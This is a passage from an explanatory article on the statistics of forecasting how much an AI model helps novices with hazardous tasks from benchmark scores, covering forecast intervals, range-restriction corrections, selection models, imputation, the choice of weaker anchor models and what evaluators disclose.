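But they estimated the line from five points, and the candidate is well outside their range. The standard error of a forecast at score x₀ is

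s √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²]

Here s is the residual scatter, n is the number of anchors and x̄ is their average score. The three terms inside the root are 1 for the candidate's own scatter, 0.2 for uncertainty in the line's height and 3.6 for uncertainty in its slope, which accounts for three-quarters of the forecast's variance. The standard error is 8.7 points. With so few anchors, the 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors on each side, from about −2% to 54%.

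This formula doesn't include the reference population's spread, so raising the correlation to 0.97 doesn't change the forecast. The developer still can't rule out the danger threshold.

The interval reaches 54% for a model weaker than five others that all stayed below 40%, which may seem absurdly high. Most people would reasonably assume that a weaker model helps no more than a stronger one, on average, but that assumption comes from outside the data and doesn't rule out a result above 40%. If the true line were flat at the anchors' average of 35%, a scatter of 4 points would still put about one model in ten above 40%.

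### Adding two weaker anchors

Now suppose that the next trial includes two weaker models. One scores 50 and its users complete 15% of the tasks, and the other scores 60 and its users complete 26%. The correlation across all seven anchors is 0.94. The table also shows the effect of adding only the weaker of the two, and of spending the money on two more frontier models instead:

| Anchors | 95% interval for the slope | Forecast at a score of 62 | 95% interval |
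|---|---|---|---|
| Five frontier models | −1.25 to 2.75 | 26 | −2 to 54 |
| Plus two more at 70 and 78, if the line and scatter stay the same | −0.46 to 1.96 | 26 | 8 to 44 |
| Plus the model scoring 50 | 0.41 to 1.25 | 25 | 14 to 36 |
| Plus the models scoring 50 and 60 | 0.45 to 1.13 | 25.7 | 16 to 35 |

Including weaker anchors hardly changes the forecast, but it brings the upper limit below the threshold. Adding one weak model lowers this candidate's upper limit more than adding two frontier models, even at the ends of the frontier range, where they improve the slope estimate most.

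Case II corrected the five anchors' correlation to 0.91 for a population with a standard deviation of 10. The seven anchors' invented scores have that standard deviation, and their correlation is 0.94. The two values are close, but the interval around the corrected one ran from −0.93 to almost 1, so the correction gave no reason to trust its result. The interval for the seven anchors is 0.62 to 0.99.

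All of this gain depends on the same line holding from 50 to 78. The model scoring 60 provides some check, since its result is within 3 points of the line through the other six. Without it, the evaluators would have had no anchor between 50 and 70 to check the line against. A more cautious evaluator could fit a curve to all seven anchors, which gives a forecast of 27% with an interval from 14% to 39%, so the conclusion barely holds.

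The benchmark is still no better at ranking the five frontier models, despite the higher correlation.

### Which way the errors point

For a danger threshold, whether a low validity estimate is cautious depends on whether the candidate scores above or below the anchors. Researchers sometimes treat a low estimate as the cautious choice because it means claiming less for the test.

Any fitted line passes through the anchors' average, here a score of 74 and an outcome of 35%. A slope that is too flat therefore raises forecasts for weaker models and lowers them for stronger ones. The table gives the forecasts for the candidate and for a stronger model that scores 84:

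| Slope | Candidate scoring 62 | Stronger model scoring 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (benchmark ignored) | 35 | 35 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 39 |
| 0.75 | 26 | 42.5 |
| 1.10 | 22 | 46 |

If the true slope is 0.75, an evaluator who uses 0.40 will forecast too high a result for the weaker model, which might delay a harmless release. They will also forecast 39% for the stronger model, just below the threshold, when the correct forecast is above it. An evaluator who dropped the benchmark because its correlation was nonsignificant would forecast 35% for every future model, however capable.

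Most developers worry more about their next frontier model than about a weaker one, so a slope that is too flat is the more dangerous error for them. Evaluators often choose models by overall ability, which flattens the slope. A slope that is too steep has the opposite effects, and it is the more dangerous error when a developer argues that a small model is harmless.

The two uses sometimes call for different safeguards in the same report. An evaluator could use the upper limit of each forecast's interval for both models, since the interval widens with distance from the anchors in either direction. This protects against sampling error but not against bias in the slope caused by selection.

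### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Data needed | Main assumption | Result with five anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the slope, scatter and anchor range without correction | The anchors' scores and outcomes | The line stays straight as far as the candidate | A forecast with a very wide interval |
| Case II with a range of u | Also the spread of scores in the reference population | Evaluators chose models by score, and the line and scatter are the same throughout the population | 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the spread |
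| Case III with a range of u | Also the variable that evaluators selected on, and its spread | Selection worked through that variable, with straight lines and constant scatter | A value whose sign can depend on chance |
| Selection model | Data on models with and without trials | The analyst has modelled the choice of models correctly, and errors are normal | Almost nothing left to estimate the scatter |
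| Multiple imputation | Scores for models without trials | Given the recorded variables, a model's outcome didn't affect whether it had a trial | The same line, with no new information about it |
| Weaker anchors | More participants and suitable models | One line fits weak and strong models | A forecast of 16% to 35% once two are added |

Reporting the fitted line without a correction is the least ambitious remedy and the hardest to abuse, but readers can't tell from the slope alone whether it is biased.

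Case III is more fragile than Case II because it uses three correlations estimated from the same few anchors. Suppose the evaluators chose models by a capability index with a u of 0.3, and among the anchors the index correlates at 0.5 with the benchmark and at 0.4 with the outcome. The corrected correlation is 0.85. If the index's correlation with the outcome were −0.4 instead, which a sample of five models is too small to rule out, the corrected correlation would be −0.48.

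With more data, choosing a method that fits the selection rule matters more than choosing the most sophisticated one. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* simulated 1,000 applicants, with selection based on the sum of two scores, and compared four correction methods. When only the top 100 had outcomes, the typical error was about 0.10 for Case III and for two methods that fill in or model the missing outcomes, but 0.17 for Case II. The paper also analysed 207 students admitted to a German medical school. Their science test scores had an observed correlation of 0.39 with later examination results. Case III and the two missing-data methods raised it to 0.59 or 0.60, while Case II raised it to 0.56.

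### Selection models

A *selection model* is meant to remove the bias in the slope by modelling how cases got into the sample. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version. The standard example is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs.

When evaluators choose a low-scoring model for some other strength, an ordinary regression wrongly credits that strength to the low score, which flattens the line. Heckman's method has two steps:

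1. Use every model, with or without a trial, to estimate the probability that evaluators would choose it. From this, calculate a number for each model in a trial, called the *inverse Mills ratio*, which is larger when its selection was more surprising.
2. Fit the regression of outcome on score with that number as an extra predictor, so that the slope no longer absorbs the effect of selection.

Dunbar and Linn tried this on 5,000 simulated cases with a slope of 0.60, selected on a variable that correlated at 0.90 with the predictor. Keeping the top half lowered the slope to 0.53, and the method restored it to 0.60. Keeping the top tenth, about 500 cases, lowered it to 0.41, and the method overshot to 0.72. The standard error rose from 0.07 to 0.24, so the correction was too uncertain to be very useful. The extra predictor was not statistically significant in either case, so an analyst could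 have wrongly concluded that selection had no effect.

The inverse Mills ratio often nearly duplicates the predictors already in the regression. In *Is the Magic Still There?*, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of the method, often to study prison sentences. They cite studies in which the ratio correlated at 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime. The remedy is an *exclusion restriction*, a variable that affects whether a case enters the sample but has no direct effect on the outcome. Only four of the applications they reviewed had one that might be valid.

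Without such a variable, the method can be worse than doing nothing. The uncorrected estimate is biased, but corrected estimates may vary so much that any one of them is usually further from the truth. Bushway and colleagues also criticise the practice of declaring selection harmless when corrected and uncorrected results match, because that assumes the correction worked.

The date when recruitment begins might serve as an exclusion restriction for AI trials. A model released a week before that date can enter the trial and one released a week after can't, for reasons probably unrelated to how much it helps novices. This would be useful with dozens of trials, but with five anchors, the second step has to estimate an intercept, a slope and the effect of selection, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for judging the scatter. If the evaluators chose models purely by score, the ordinary slope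 is already unbiased and the correction only adds noise.

### Imputing the missing outcomes

Public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of models that have never been in a trial, and analysts may be tempted to use these scores by imputing the missing trial outcomes.

The simplest form of imputation gives each model the outcome that the line predicts. This is a mistake because every imputed point then falls exactly on the line, which inflates the correlation. With the five anchors, 95 imputed models and a standard deviation of 10 across all the scores, the correlation would be above 0.99. Multiple imputation avoids this by adding random scatter to the imputed outcomes. A proper version also varies the line between completed data sets, because five anchors determine it poorly.

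Even then, as with Case II, the 95 extra scores add no information about the slope beyond what the trials provide. Using more completed data sets barely reduces the error. In a preliminary test by Pfaffel and colleagues with 70% of outcomes missing, the typical error was 0.163 with five completed data sets, 0.161 with 20 and 0.158 with 50.

The method also assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*. Despite the name, this allows the choice of models to depend on anything the analyst has recorded and included in the analysis, such as the benchmark score. The choice must not depend on the outcome after accounting for those variables. The assumption would fail if someone commissioned a trial because a model had already given alarming help, or if a developer published only its reassuring results.

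Imputation is more useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on guesses about the missing models. Dunbar and Linn describe an approach, based on Donald Rubin's work, in which the analyst fills in the missing outcomes under different assumptions and compares the results. For the candidate scoring 62, the evaluators could assume that the line continues below 70 (a forecast of 26%), levels off there (32%) or becomes twice as steep (20%). All three forecasts are below the threshold, so the evaluators are less concerned about the line's shape than about its uncertain slope. Dunbar and Linn stress that this approach formalises how the missing cases might affect the result but does not replace observing them.

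### Do older models differ in kind?

Older models are the obvious weaker anchors to add to a planned trial, but using them has a serious drawback, because an old model may be unable to read photographs, use tools or work through a problem before answering, while a new small model with the same benchmark score may do all three. If those abilities help novices, the two models belong on different lines relating benchmark score to novice performance, and results from the old model will predict results from the new one poorly.

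Suppose the two weaker anchors in the example are old models, and that current models with the same scores would have brought people to 23% and 34% instead of 15% and 26%. The forecast for the candidate would then be 30%, with an interval from 19% to 41%. This 8-point difference between generations is enough to bring the threshold back inside the interval.

The objection that weak models may differ in kind from strong ones is a good reason to choose weak anchors carefully, but it doesn't support using frontier anchors alone. If they do differ, a line fitted to frontier models doesn't apply to weak models either. A developer who uses that line to forecast a small model's effect is also assuming that weak and strong models follow the same relationship, and has no data to test that assumption.

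How much a missing feature matters also depends on whether people use it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, according to METR's February post. For them, a model's inability to read images would have made no difference. That share would probably be lower now that more people are used to photographing a problem and asking about it.

Evaluators can also get a weak anchor by weakening a current model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying a model's tools, its computing time per answer and the software around it to find the conditions in which it helps people most. Restricting the same settings would give anchors of the same generation with lower scores, provided the evaluators run the benchmark under the same limits. However, a strong model given little computing time may still have far more knowledge than a weak one, and it may fail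 on different questions. A smaller current model from the same developer is often a better match, particularly since small current models are most likely to need an inability argument.

A trial could test the objection by including an old model and a small or weakened current one with roughly equal scores. If people did about equally well with both, the evaluators could use older anchors with more confidence. If people did much better with the current model, the evaluators should fit separate lines or drop the older anchors. With only two models the test would be rough, but it would be more informative than adding another pair of frontier models.

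### Whether to correct, and what to disclose

For a small set of anchors, an evaluator can take the decisions in this order:

1. **Name the decision.** If the question is whether a particular model could cross a threshold, use the forecast and its interval, and leave the correlation alone. Corrections are for comparing benchmarks or describing a benchmark's validity in a named population.
2. **Establish how the anchors were chosen.** If evaluators selected on the score, the slope is usable. If they selected on something else that they recorded, include it in the regression when there are enough anchors. If they selected on signs of danger, or nobody knows, treat the slope as possibly biased in either direction.
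3. **Locate the candidate.** If it falls outside the anchors' range, the forecast depends on the line continuing, and the evaluator should try at least one curve as well.
4. **Compare the upper limit of the forecast with the threshold.** If the limit is higher, the benchmark doesn't support an inability argument, however high the correlation. The developer then needs other evidence or a new anchor close to the candidate.
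5. **Correct only with a known selection rule and a reference population chosen in advance.** Use Case II for selection on the score and Case III for selection on another recorded variable. Give the result for several values of u, with intervals. If those intervals cover nearly every possible correlation, as they do with five anchors, leave the corrected value out of the argument.
6. **Plan the next trial around the gap.** Put the new anchors where the uncertain decisions are, which will usually mean below the frontier for inability arguments.

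The fourth step puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that a nonsignificant result in an individual trial should not count as evidence of safety unless a further test shows that the effect lies within preset limits, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

Each anchor's benchmark score and outcome are the most useful data to disclose. These five pairs of numbers fit on one line and let any reader recalculate every figure in this example under different assumptions. The evaluator should also report the number of participants behind each outcome, the results of the group without AI, the tools and safeguards in place during both the trial and the benchmark, and the reasons for choosing those models.

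If the report includes a corrected correlation, it should also give the uncorrected one, the formula, the reference population and its standard deviation. Developers who may not want to publish outcomes for hazardous tasks could give the full data to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish the slope, the scatter, the range of scores and the number of anchors. Readers could then at least see when a confident claim depends on five models.
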